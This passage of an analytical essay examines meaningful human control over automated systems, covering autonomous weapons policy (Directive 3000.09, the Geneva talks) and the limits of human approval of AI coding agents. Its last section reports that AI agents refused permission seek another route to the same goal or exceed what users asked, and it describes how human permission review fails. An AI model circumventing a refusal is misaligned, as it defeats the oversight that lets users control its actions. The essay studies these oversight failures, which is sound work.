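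People cannot justify their aims forever either, so human reasoning is not shown to be different just because the loops end somewhere. Control theory does not settle whether a revision improves the target or only changes it. The four requirements that Chin and colleagues set for control include the ability to revise goals, but no moral test of the ideals at the top. One could require the outermost loop to compare its targets with the reasons people really have. The argument would then succeed, but only because someone had put the idea of a good reason into the reference value.

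How well this works therefore depends on what kind of reason a system has to track. Motivating reasons, such as intentions and plans, work fairly well as targets because people can state them, as a driver does by entering a destination. If tracking concerns normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp argues, a list of what people want is not enough, because they can want the wrong things.

### From braking now to getting home

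Motivating reasons can conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Intentions, such as to brake now, are at the proximal end. Plans, such as to get home safely, are further away, and norms and values, which may belong to legislators or to society as a whole, are at the distal end. They drew on the philosophers Michael Bratman, who studied how plans coordinate people's actions over time, and Joseph Raz, who counted norms among the reasons for action.

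Distal reasons usually influence behaviour through proximal ones. A driver gets home by taking a certain road, and follows that road by steering and braking at the right moments. The scale from proximal to distal reasons roughly matches Michon's levels, with immediate intentions at the operational level and plans at the strategic level, but it extends beyond plans to norms and values. Position on the scale is relative and does not measure a delay in seconds. Someone steering a Mars rover from Earth waits many minutes for a response, but the intention to avoid a crater is still more proximal than the plan for the mission.

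A car can respond well to each immediate reason and still fail to serve the driver's broader plan. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to that plan in two ways. Its sensors did not recognise the lorry. It also could not detect that the driver was unable to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control if it makes a system more responsive to the relevant reasons.

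An engineer might say that the car lacked an outer loop. That seems right, since arriving safely is a target that designers can partly translate into measurements and responses. It is harder to decide which reason should prevail when several conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two simple rules as an example:

1. Follow a proximal reason unless a more distal one conflicts with it.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, follow the most proximal.

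In the first story, Lucy is driving home manually in thick fog. Her car lets her steer until it detects a wreck ahead, then swerves around it because her intention to go straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In the second, John reaches the same wreck and tries to drive on, although he knows he should help. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help. The duty to rescue takes priority because it is more distal than his plan to go home.

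These rules use distance as a substitute for importance. If John were rushing a badly injured passenger to hospital, the car would still stop, because the duty to rescue would be more distal than his plan. Its designers could treat the passenger's need as another distal reason, but if it were as distal as the duty, the rules would provide no way to decide which should prevail. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that other rules could give drivers more freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. Designers can use the scale to list possible targets and see how they are related, but not to choose among them.

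### When reasons fix no single target

Sometimes reasons do not settle what to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that this is common and that work on meaningful human control has largely overlooked it. He means choices in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good either. Raz's example is someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the careers were exactly equally good, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice. For many people the higher salary wouldn't settle the matter, which suggests that the careers were not equally good to begin with.

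More information or computing power would not help, because there is no best answer to find. Kozlovski gives the example of an officer who has to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. The officer could negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to have a computer assign a number to each consideration and calculate a result.

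He makes a similar objection to the scale of proximal and distal reasons. If each reason received a numerical "proximity value", designers would have to invent a unit of measurement that may not exist. This objection only partly succeeds, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that the relative position of reasons is what matters, and people can put things in order without a unit. But an order does not help when two conflicting reasons are at the same distance. The law behind the benefits system, for example, aims to pay everyone who is entitled and to pay nobody else, and neither aim is more distal.

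The agency might have to choose between two versions of its software:

| | Wrong suspensions per day | Undue payments per day |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 | 40 |
| Version B | 20 | 15 |

If a wrong suspension is twice as bad as an undue payment, version A has a cost of 60 and version B a cost of 55, so B is better. If it is three times as bad, the costs are 70 and 75, and A is better. A controller that minimises this cost needs a definite weight, even if the reasons do not determine one. The controller's choice looks equally precise whether the weight is well justified or an engineer made it up.

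Kozlovski sees this kind of case as a problem for tracking because he thinks a system has to determine what to do from the balance of reasons. On a less strict reading of the condition, a system can be responsive to reasons that permit both versions while using either one, as long as it would change if the reasons came to rule that version out. Tracking is then compatible with several targets, whereas a controller that minimises a cost needs a single target.

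Control theory can allow some of this freedom by using a range instead of a single target, as the office does when any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees is acceptable. The reasons would set the limits of the range. However, someone at a benefits agency still has to choose one version within the range and apply it consistently. If the agency used version A on Mondays and version B on Tuesdays, similar claimants would be treated differently for no good reason.

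Kozlovski does not claim to have a remedy, but he suggests three directions for research. Designers could have systems detect such choices and refer them to a person, although frequent referrals would make a system much less useful. Designers could also build in a way to resolve the choices, such as giving a vague standard a more precise meaning. Another way draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that people can create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it. The third direction is to look for versions of meaningful human control that do not centre on reasons. Kozlovski thinks this might work for tracing in some systems, but he doubts that tracking can do without reasons.

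For the agency, committing to a weight seems better than leaving it to an engineer. Its directors could announce that they will count a wrong suspension as three times as bad as an undue payment, and explain why they chose that number. The controller would then have a definite target, and claimants would know whom to challenge about the number.

Underdetermined choices also make explanations harder, which matters for tracing. Kozlovski imagines a program that recommends a banana instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. The creaminess is a reason to choose the banana, but it does not explain why the pear's sweetness counted for less. The same gap is much more serious if a program recommends which of two patients should receive an organ when the reasons favour neither. A doctor who follows the recommendation cannot justify it by citing the chosen patient's age, because other facts favour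 the other patient. To answer for the decision, the doctor needs to know what trade-off the designers built into the program.

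## The standard of "appropriate human judgment"

When reasons leave several options open, a person still has to choose one. United States policy on autonomous weapons focuses on the people who make these choices. It requires that they be able to exercise enough judgment over the use of force, but it does not use control of the machine as the standard.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", in November 2012. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

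Judgment over the use of force is broader than operating a weapon. A commander exercises it by deciding whether a weapon suits a mission, and an operator by deciding whether to activate it. Neither necessarily has to approve each target. The standard also concerns whether the design allows people to exercise this judgment, so a weapon could meet it even if the operator never looked at the screen. Training, orders and the law of war have to ensure that people do exercise it.

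Some of the most important judgments come well before an attack. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law, illustrates this in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, with an imagined drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. The drone predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in 15 seconds and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

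Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. Developers had set limits on the drone's behaviour, and a campaign planner had authorised strikes in remote areas. Somebody must also have decided that the drone could fire without an answer. She is especially interested in the planning stage, which she thinks gets too little attention. Planners decide whether to use an autonomous weapon in a city or on the open sea, where it would endanger far fewer civilians.

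### A directive under revision

The Department of Defense reissued *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) on 25 January 2023, cancelling the 2012 version. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news report, described the directive's core as unchanged. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, still listed the 2023 version as the latest in March 2026.

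On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 directed the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the purpose was to keep up with rapidly changing technology. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid revision if the new version sped up deployment, compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

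The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No new version is publicly known, so the 2023 directive remains the latest established text.

### The American case against "control"

In a working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in August 2018, the United States argued, in essence, that human judgment is a better standard than human control. It reasoned that the word "control" suggests a person directing the weapon manually, but automation can often carry out a commander's intention more accurately than manual direction. In its view, the priority is that the weapon does what the commander and operators intend.

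Few advocates of meaningful human control mean manual direction. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, notes that the working paper repeatedly uses the phrase "manual control", and he thinks this reading of meaningful human control is too narrow. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), also from West Point, Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, quotes an early contributor to the debate who meant "a set of processes and rules" rather than physical control.

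The US military doesn't always use "control" in the manual sense either. Its dictionary defines airspace control as capabilities and procedures that promote the safe, efficient and flexible use of airspace. Zamani cites this definition to show that "meaningful human control" fits poorly with military vocabulary, but it also shows that the Pentagon can describe people as controlling something they don't steer.

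The American worry has some basis, because many definitions of meaningful human control require a power to intervene, although a person can have the power to abort an attack without directing it manually. DiNapoli compares four definitions, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Only the think tank's definition does not require a power to intervene. It requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators.

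The claim about accuracy is true of some weapons. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and nobody could aim it manually in time. Manual direction can also fail because a commander's instructions don't reach the weapon. Zamani gives the example of the Uran-9, a Russian combat robot whose remote control often malfunctioned in Syria.

But automation can also interfere with what people intend. In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was crossing the Singapore Strait when steering passed inadvertently from one station to another. The crew became confused, and the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker. Ten sailors died. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely. DiNapoli uses the accident to show how a focus on operators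 hides the decisions of designers. The accident also shows that a label can mean little, because the system was at first in "backup manual mode," which let other stations take over the steering unilaterally.

Testers therefore have to determine for each weapon whether automation helps. The directive has reflected this from the start. As the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012, the directive's guidelines aim to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and they list software errors, lost communications and confusion between people and machines among the possible causes.

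The argument is weakest where it moves from intentions to judgment. Suppose a commander chooses targets by lottery and the weapon hits every one. The weapon has carried out the commander's intentions perfectly, but the commander has exercised no real judgment. If carrying out intentions were all that mattered, we would have no reason to require judgment. We would want control in Flemisch and colleagues' sense, which is enough influence to get the preferred result.

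A better argument is that people need both judgment, which concerns how they reach a decision, and control, which concerns what happens because of it. An operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on can start or withhold each attack but doesn't exercise judgment. A commander who deliberates carefully but launches a weapon that mistakes a hospital for a barracks has exercised judgment but lacks control over the result. The United States is right that the power to start and stop a weapon does not guarantee judgment, but this is a reason to require judgment in addition to control rather than instead of it.

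### A commander's intention and the reasons against firing

An intention is a motivating reason, so a weapon that carries out a commander's intentions tracks the commander's motivating reasons. Tracking normative reasons can require more. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy every truck on a road, and one of the trucks is carrying refugees. The refugees are a normative reason not to destroy that truck, whatever the commander intended. If the commander meant to spare civilians, destroying it also goes against the commander's intention. But if the commander never thought about refugees, or didn't care about them, the weapon does exactly what the commander intended when it destroys the truck.

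The law of war narrows this gap. It requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, so the intentions of a commander who follows the law will reflect these reasons. But the law doesn't include every moral reason. For example, it generally permits an attack on sleeping enemy soldiers an hour before a ceasefire, even if killing them would achieve almost nothing and a commander with good judgment might spare them.

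This suggests the best defence of the American standard. People could respond to moral reasons, and weapons could carry out their decisions. If the commander judges well and the weapon is reliable, the whole system, which includes the commander, responds to the right reasons even if the weapon cannot recognise most of them.

The defence works well for a missile that arrives two minutes after launch, but less well for a munition that circles for nine hours looking for radar, because the reasons for the attack can change after the commander's last decision. A ceasefire might begin in the third hour, or an ambulance might park next to the radar in the eighth. Either someone must be able to reconsider the attack, or the weapon must respond to the change, or planners must choose an area where such changes are very unlikely. As the interval between judgment and attack grows, the quality of the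 original judgment becomes weaker evidence of whether the attack is justified.

Zamani thinks the tracking idea limits delegation, since a fully autonomous weapon has to take over functions that require human thought. But the tracking condition allows people to delegate. A commander who delegates a decision to a good deputy expects the deputy to act differently when there is a good reason to, and the condition requires the same of a system that includes a machine. It excludes a machine only if the system can't respond properly to such reasons with that machine in it.

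The difference between judgment and tracking also appears in the benefits agency example, which involves no weapons. The director might think for weeks before deciding that the software should flag everyone who misses an appointment. That decision would take a good deal of judgment, but the director would not have considered the reason that matters in the case of the woman in hospital.

### How much judgment is appropriate?

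Critics object that "appropriate" sets no threshold. Anyone who wants to use a weapon can call whatever amount of human judgment it allows appropriate. The standard seems to exclude only weapons that allow less judgment than their users think necessary.

The United States replies that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. According to the Lieber Institute article, it told the UN that computers might perform some functions better than people, while people should perform others. This position is plausible because the need for deliberation varies. The crew of a C-RAM gun can't deliberate about each mortar round, and has little to decide if the gun fires only at incoming munitions over an empty field. An attack on a building in a city requires much more thought.

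However, a threshold can vary and still be specific. Speed limits differ between types of road, but each road has a definite limit. The United States has said that the appropriate level of human judgment varies, but not how to determine it for a given weapon, target and setting. If officials published worked examples, such as the minimum time and information an operator needs before an attack in a populated area, critics would have something definite to accept or challenge.

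The law often uses vague standards, such as the reasonable care required of drivers. These standards work because courts apply them to particular cases, and their decisions gradually make the standards more precise. Directive 3000.09, however, is an internal policy, so the department that wants a weapon also interprets the word "appropriate". The government can also change the policy quickly, as the 90-day deadline shows.

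Another problem with the phrase "levels of human judgment" is that it suggests a scale without defining what the scale measures. More time, better information, fewer simultaneous decisions and an earlier choice of where to send the weapon may all allow more judgment. These can conflict. For example, an operator might get a minute with a blurred image or three seconds with a clear one.

The same information can lead to different decisions depending on how it is displayed. Trabucco compares a screen that reports a 95% probability that the target is an enemy with one that emphasises the 5% probability that it is not. The second screen makes it more obvious that one attack in 20 would probably kill civilians. If operators approve the attack with one screen and refuse it with the other, the designer of the display has influenced the decision without changing the facts, the time available or anyone's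 authority.

The director of the benefits agency could similarly call 48 seconds per case appropriate because the software is right 95% of the time. A claimant could reply that even ten minutes would be useless when the caseworker's screen shows only a missed appointment. The claimant has the better argument, but the word "appropriate" doesn't settle the disagreement. To settle it, we have to say what the caseworker needs to be able to judge, which here is whether the claimant had a good excuse.

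"Meaningful" has the same weakness. Article 36 conceded this in 2016, and Trabucco finds no agreement on where the threshold for meaningful human control lies. Zamani proposes using meaningful human control mainly as a framework for making and enforcing rules, including legal reviews of new weapons and design safeguards, and no longer as a test for battlefield decisions. He compares it with the legal tests for whether a state is responsible for a private group's actions, which were not designed to establish an individual's criminal guilt.

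His distinction is useful but incomplete. Legal reviewers can reject a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians, but they can't determine whether a weapon that passed is suitable for a particular street on a market day. The commander who has to decide that needs a standard too.

### Software that proposes targets

DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for the use of AI in targeting. He thinks the department already applies such a standard in practice, though in a disjointed way, and that it should stop describing its systems in terms of loops.

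Officials have described American policy in terms of a human in the loop, although Pentagon policy never mentions a loop. In 2021, an officer responsible for defences against small drones told reporters that the military lacked the authority "to have a human out of the loop". Three years later, the Pentagon's chief AI officer doubted that a human could still be in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli also complains that the loop metaphor places people around a machine, when people should direct a war and use machines as tools.

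His most important criticism concerns what the directive leaves out. It covers weapon systems but excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Much of the software that helps decide whom to attack is therefore outside its scope. DiNapoli gives the example of three systems that the US Army tested together in 2020:

- TITAN, a ground station, combines data from many sources.
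- Prometheus uses these data to recognise threats and produce target coordinates.
- FIRESTORM recommends a weapon for each target.

None of the three is a weapon, so the directive does not apply to them. An officer might follow their recommendations and fire an ordinary artillery gun. Software would then have found the target and chosen the gun without any autonomous weapon being involved. Such software can also fall outside the legal reviews that states conduct for new weapons.

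Israel's Gospel system shows that this is already happening outside tests. According to press reports that DiNapoli cites, it recommends targets in Gaza to human analysts. Israel's forces had often run out of targets in earlier conflicts, but with AI they could produce new ones faster than they attacked them. People still approve the recommendations, which makes the process look safer than an autonomous weapon. But the speed of the software determines how many recommendations the analysts face, much as the flags determine the caseworker's workload.

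The Pentagon could close this gap by extending the directive to targeting software while still asking for appropriate judgment, so the gap alone does not show that "control" is the better word. CSIS recommends a similar extension, which would treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A stronger reason to prefer control is that several people can each exercise good judgment over one step without anyone being able to influence the result. One officer may check the data, another the coordinates and a third the choice of gun, while each assumes that someone else has checked whether the building is a school.

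DiNapoli proposes that human control is generally meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. He imagines an intelligence analyst who must use an AI platform to list ten priority targets. She shapes the list by choosing the parameters, but DiNapoli also requires understanding because her control is largely an illusion if she has no idea why the platform ranked one house above another.

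Understanding a system's effects, as the definition requires, is half of the tracing condition, and shaping them is close to control in the engineer's sense. But the definition doesn't require the analyst to realise that others may hold her to account, or the system to respond to moral reasons. DiNapoli intends it as a baseline and warns that a higher or more detailed standard would be less useful. The question he raises about human-in-the-loop oversight, how much human involvement is enough, also applies to a baseline this general.

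He deliberately leaves out a power to intervene, partly because at least 30 countries already use defensive systems with some autonomy. Common practice is weak evidence, because many countries could be using weapons they don't properly control. A better argument for his position is that nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it, yet we don't conclude that the gunner lacked control. But the gunner chose where the shell would land, and it arrives within minutes. When a weapon chooses its own target hours later, the power to intervene gives a person control over the target that the original decision can't.

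### Judgment and control in the Geneva talks

Diplomats in Geneva have tried to combine the two ideas. In 2023, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked their group of governmental experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, developed a "rolling text" from 2024 and revised it from session to session. Drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Judgement" is the American term and "control" is the campaigners' term, while "context-appropriate" reflects the American view that the right level depends on the situation.

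This compromise is better than choosing either "judgment" or "control" alone, since a person can judge well but be unable to affect the outcome, or can control a system without thinking carefully about its use. But it doesn't resolve the dispute over thresholds, because states could still disagree about what a given context requires.

States' submissions to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 went into more detail. According to the Lieber Institute article's summary, people need sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings, and they must be able to exercise the judgment that the law of war requires. They must also be able to limit the weapon's tasks and targets, limit the duration, area and scale of its use, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off. Judgment is one component of control on this list, so the two are not rival standards.

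Zamani objects that the list combines legal duties with technical features that not every weapon can have. For example, some munitions can't return once activated, and it is unclear whether the list would prohibit them. He also asks whether the judgment "required" by the law is what existing rules require or what new rules for autonomous weapons might add.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 had done so a year later. The experts adopted the report of their 2024–2026 sessions on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

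The convention's Review Conference was then due to decide in November whether to negotiate a treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a Peruvian ambassador then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument.

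The conference settled for a two-year mandate to develop an instrument that may or may not be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties chose "develop". Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told Anews and other media that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

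The vote and the result differ largely because of the convention's procedure. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A text that mentions only control would therefore need the consent of the United States, which has argued against that standard since 2018.

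## Why approval or monitoring by a human may not amount to control

Critics argue that a person can approve or monitor every decision a system makes and still not control it. On this view, a government can't show that its weapons are under human control just by pointing to the officer who approves each attack, and a benefits agency can't show control just by pointing to its caseworker. This criticism doesn't depend on the reasons-based account. An engineer or a defender of the American standard can accept most of it, though each would explain the lack of control differently.

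### The insufficiency argument

The argument has two premises:

1. A person controls a process only if they can affect the parts of it that matter and can tell when they should.
2. Someone can approve or monitor every output of a process without being able to do this.

Approval and monitoring are therefore not sufficient for control. The second premise rests on three problems that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven identified: a person may influence the wrong part of the causal chain, have too little information or too few options, or lack the capacity to respond. All three problems affect people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out a task in many steps.

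Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they do something risky, such as deleting a file. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, an agent that is refused permission will look for another way to reach the same goal. It can also do more than the user asked for without exceeding its permissions. The user can therefore approve or refuse single steps but has much less influence over how the agent interprets the task. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* describes a similar arrangement in ATLAS, a US Army targeting system for ground vehicles. ATLAS gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The operator can reject everything on the list but has no influence on how the software compiled it.

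Reviewers also commonly lack information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains. A user who sees only those words can't make an informed choice, however long they look. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went through automatically. Some users turn off approval requests because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

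A person may also lose the capacity to respond. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more by itself, so they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who supervise agents. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for a loss of skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so the size of the effect on supervisors is uncertain.

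The argument shows only that approval does not guarantee control. Approval may still be necessary for control in some settings, and many approvers have everything they need to exercise control, such as a bank manager who spends an hour on a loan application before signing it.

### The operator and the light bulb

In the standard example, a person sits in a room and presses a button by reflex every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe this case in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, citing earlier work by the philosopher Peter Asaro. They accept that a human has fired the weapon but deny that the human has meaningful control over it, because the operator knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

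An operator can rely on a machine and still be in control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot is in control because the pilot combines this information with knowledge of the weapon, the potential targets and the overall situation to judge whether the attack is lawful and appropriate. They also think a pilot may bomb a target that others selected without having all the information they had, as long as the pilot doesn't trust them blindly.

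The four conceptions of control give these verdicts on the operator:

| Conception | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loop models | In the loop | The weapon can't fire until the operator presses the button |
| Reasons-based account | Not in control | The operator would press the button whatever the reasons against firing |
| Control-theoretic account | Not in control | The operator can't observe the target and has only one response to the light |
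| Appropriate human judgment | No judgment exercised | The operator has no basis for deciding whether to fire |

The operator passes the first test only if having a place in the process is enough for control. Sharkey, for example, would say the operator fails because they do not deliberate.

On the reasons-based account, whether a weapon is under human control depends on the whole system, not only on its operator. Suppose an operator fires whenever a light comes on, and a commander switches on the light only after carefully studying each target. The operator adds no judgment, but the system could still meet the account's two conditions: it could respond to moral reasons, and its results could be traced back to the commander. If a computer switches on the light instead, and nobody has checked whether it can tell a tank from an ambulance, the system fails both conditions.

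The American standard considers commanders as well as operators, so the careful commander might satisfy it. However, Horowitz and Scharre list further requirements in the 2012 directive, including training, realistic tests, and an interface that makes the weapon's operation transparent to trained operators, which a light bulb alone hardly does.

This setup fails by the standards of control theory, even without considering morality. The operator lacks a sensor, since the light doesn't show who is at the target and nobody reports back what the weapon hit. Wilson, Swana and colleagues stress in *Humanwashing* (2026) that decision systems often lack the feedback path of an engineer's control loop. The operator also lacks a suitable range of responses, because they always do the same thing when the light goes on.

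An engineer could repair both defects. Suppose a red lamp now comes on whenever the target is outside the permitted area, and the operator is told to press the button only if the lamp is off. The operator and the lamp together keep attacks within the area, so on the control-theoretic account they control where the weapon strikes, even if the operator believes they are taking a test of reaction times. But an operator who believed that could not satisfy the tracing condition, because they would not know that their button kills people or that anyone might blame them for it. The two accounts therefore disagree about this operator, although they agree about the original one.

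### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

In practice, human approvers are usually free to disagree with the machine, and some do. Whether they disagree in the right cases is an empirical question. Psychologists have studied automation bias in aviation for decades, and recent experiments have extended this research to AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one of these experiments, in which 2,784 participants labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude toward AI. If the caseworker can approve a suspension with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the form will probably cause some wrong suspensions.

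*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a comparison of people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves, then saw a recommendation that was sometimes wrong. The rate of automation bias, counted as abandoning one's own answer to follow bad advice, was no higher than 9.0% in either group. But the caseworker sees the software's answer before forming a view, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system in that order.

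The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon's online task marketplace for jobs in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under these conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The review suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. Its sample is too small to separate the effect of incentives from that of expertise, but the results are a reason not to assume that trained staff approve everything blindly.

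Even alert people may not improve the result. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of humans working with AI. On average, humans and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Working together tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the human, and to improve it otherwise.

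The review by Wilson and colleagues undermines the assumption that adding a human always improves a system's decisions, but it doesn't support their inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, a weak model 75%, and the two together 84%, four points better than the person alone. With a better model that is right 95% of the time, the pair reaches 91%. That is four points worse than the better model alone, but the pair makes fewer mistakes than it did with the weak model.

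### Approving what AI agents do

Coding agents provide a particularly direct test because they repeatedly ask the same person for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

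Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, where a mistake would have affected them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. These limits make the exact figures doubtful for professionals at work, but 13.6% would need a very large correction to indicate reliable review.

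Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The 97% rate alone doesn't show that users approve requests without checking them, since a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. Comparing the two rates is more informative. The same people are apparently much more critical of a whole plan than of a single command, although plans may also contain more to object to.

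Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they work with coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Careful review of an agent's code therefore doesn't guarantee careful review of its actions. Some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, may leave no trace in the code.

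Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review approval requests less closely, so scrutiny may be weakest where agents do the most.

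The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports, and approving something without close review isn't always careless. Developers were most likely to do this for access to the internet and connected tools (36%) and least likely for secrets and other sensitive files (21%), which suggests that they pay some attention to risk. But *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

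### Twenty-four wrong suspensions

The benefits agency's software wrongly flags 30 people a day. If the caseworker catches 20% of these errors, 6 people keep their payments and 24 lose them. At that rate, the caseworker approves 6,000 wrong suspensions over 250 working days.

An inspector who saw only approval rates would find it hard to tell a caseworker who misses four-fifths of the errors from one who misses none. If 30 of 600 flags are wrong and the caseworker notices and refuses only six of them, they approve 594 flags, or 99%. A caseworker who caught all 30 would approve 570, or 95%.

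To stay within a limit of five wrong suspensions a day, the caseworker would have to catch 25 of the 30 errors, or 83%. Better software could achieve almost the same result with no change in the caseworker. If only 1% of flags were wrong, there would be six errors a day, and a caseworker who still caught 20% would let through 4.8 on average, which would count as under control by the agency's standard. But the software might still ignore hospital stays, and the few people wrongly suspended might all be hospital patients, in which case the process would still fail to track the excuse.

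### Who takes the blame?

An approver who prevents few errors may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

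Adding a human approver can turn a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly answer for a harm, into a crumple zone, where someone is unfairly made to answer for it. Horowitz and Scharre illustrate how a weapon's failure might leave nobody accountable with a case from 2003, early in the Iraq War, when the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Requiring an operator to click before every shot would identify someone to hold responsible, but it would not by itself help the operator recognise a friendly aircraft.

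Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of such labels "humanwashing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate how green they are. They point out that the law can reward it, since an organisation could reduce its obligations by saying that a human was involved. A proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, and some rights under the GDPR apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. They also quote the researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. They advise asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it.

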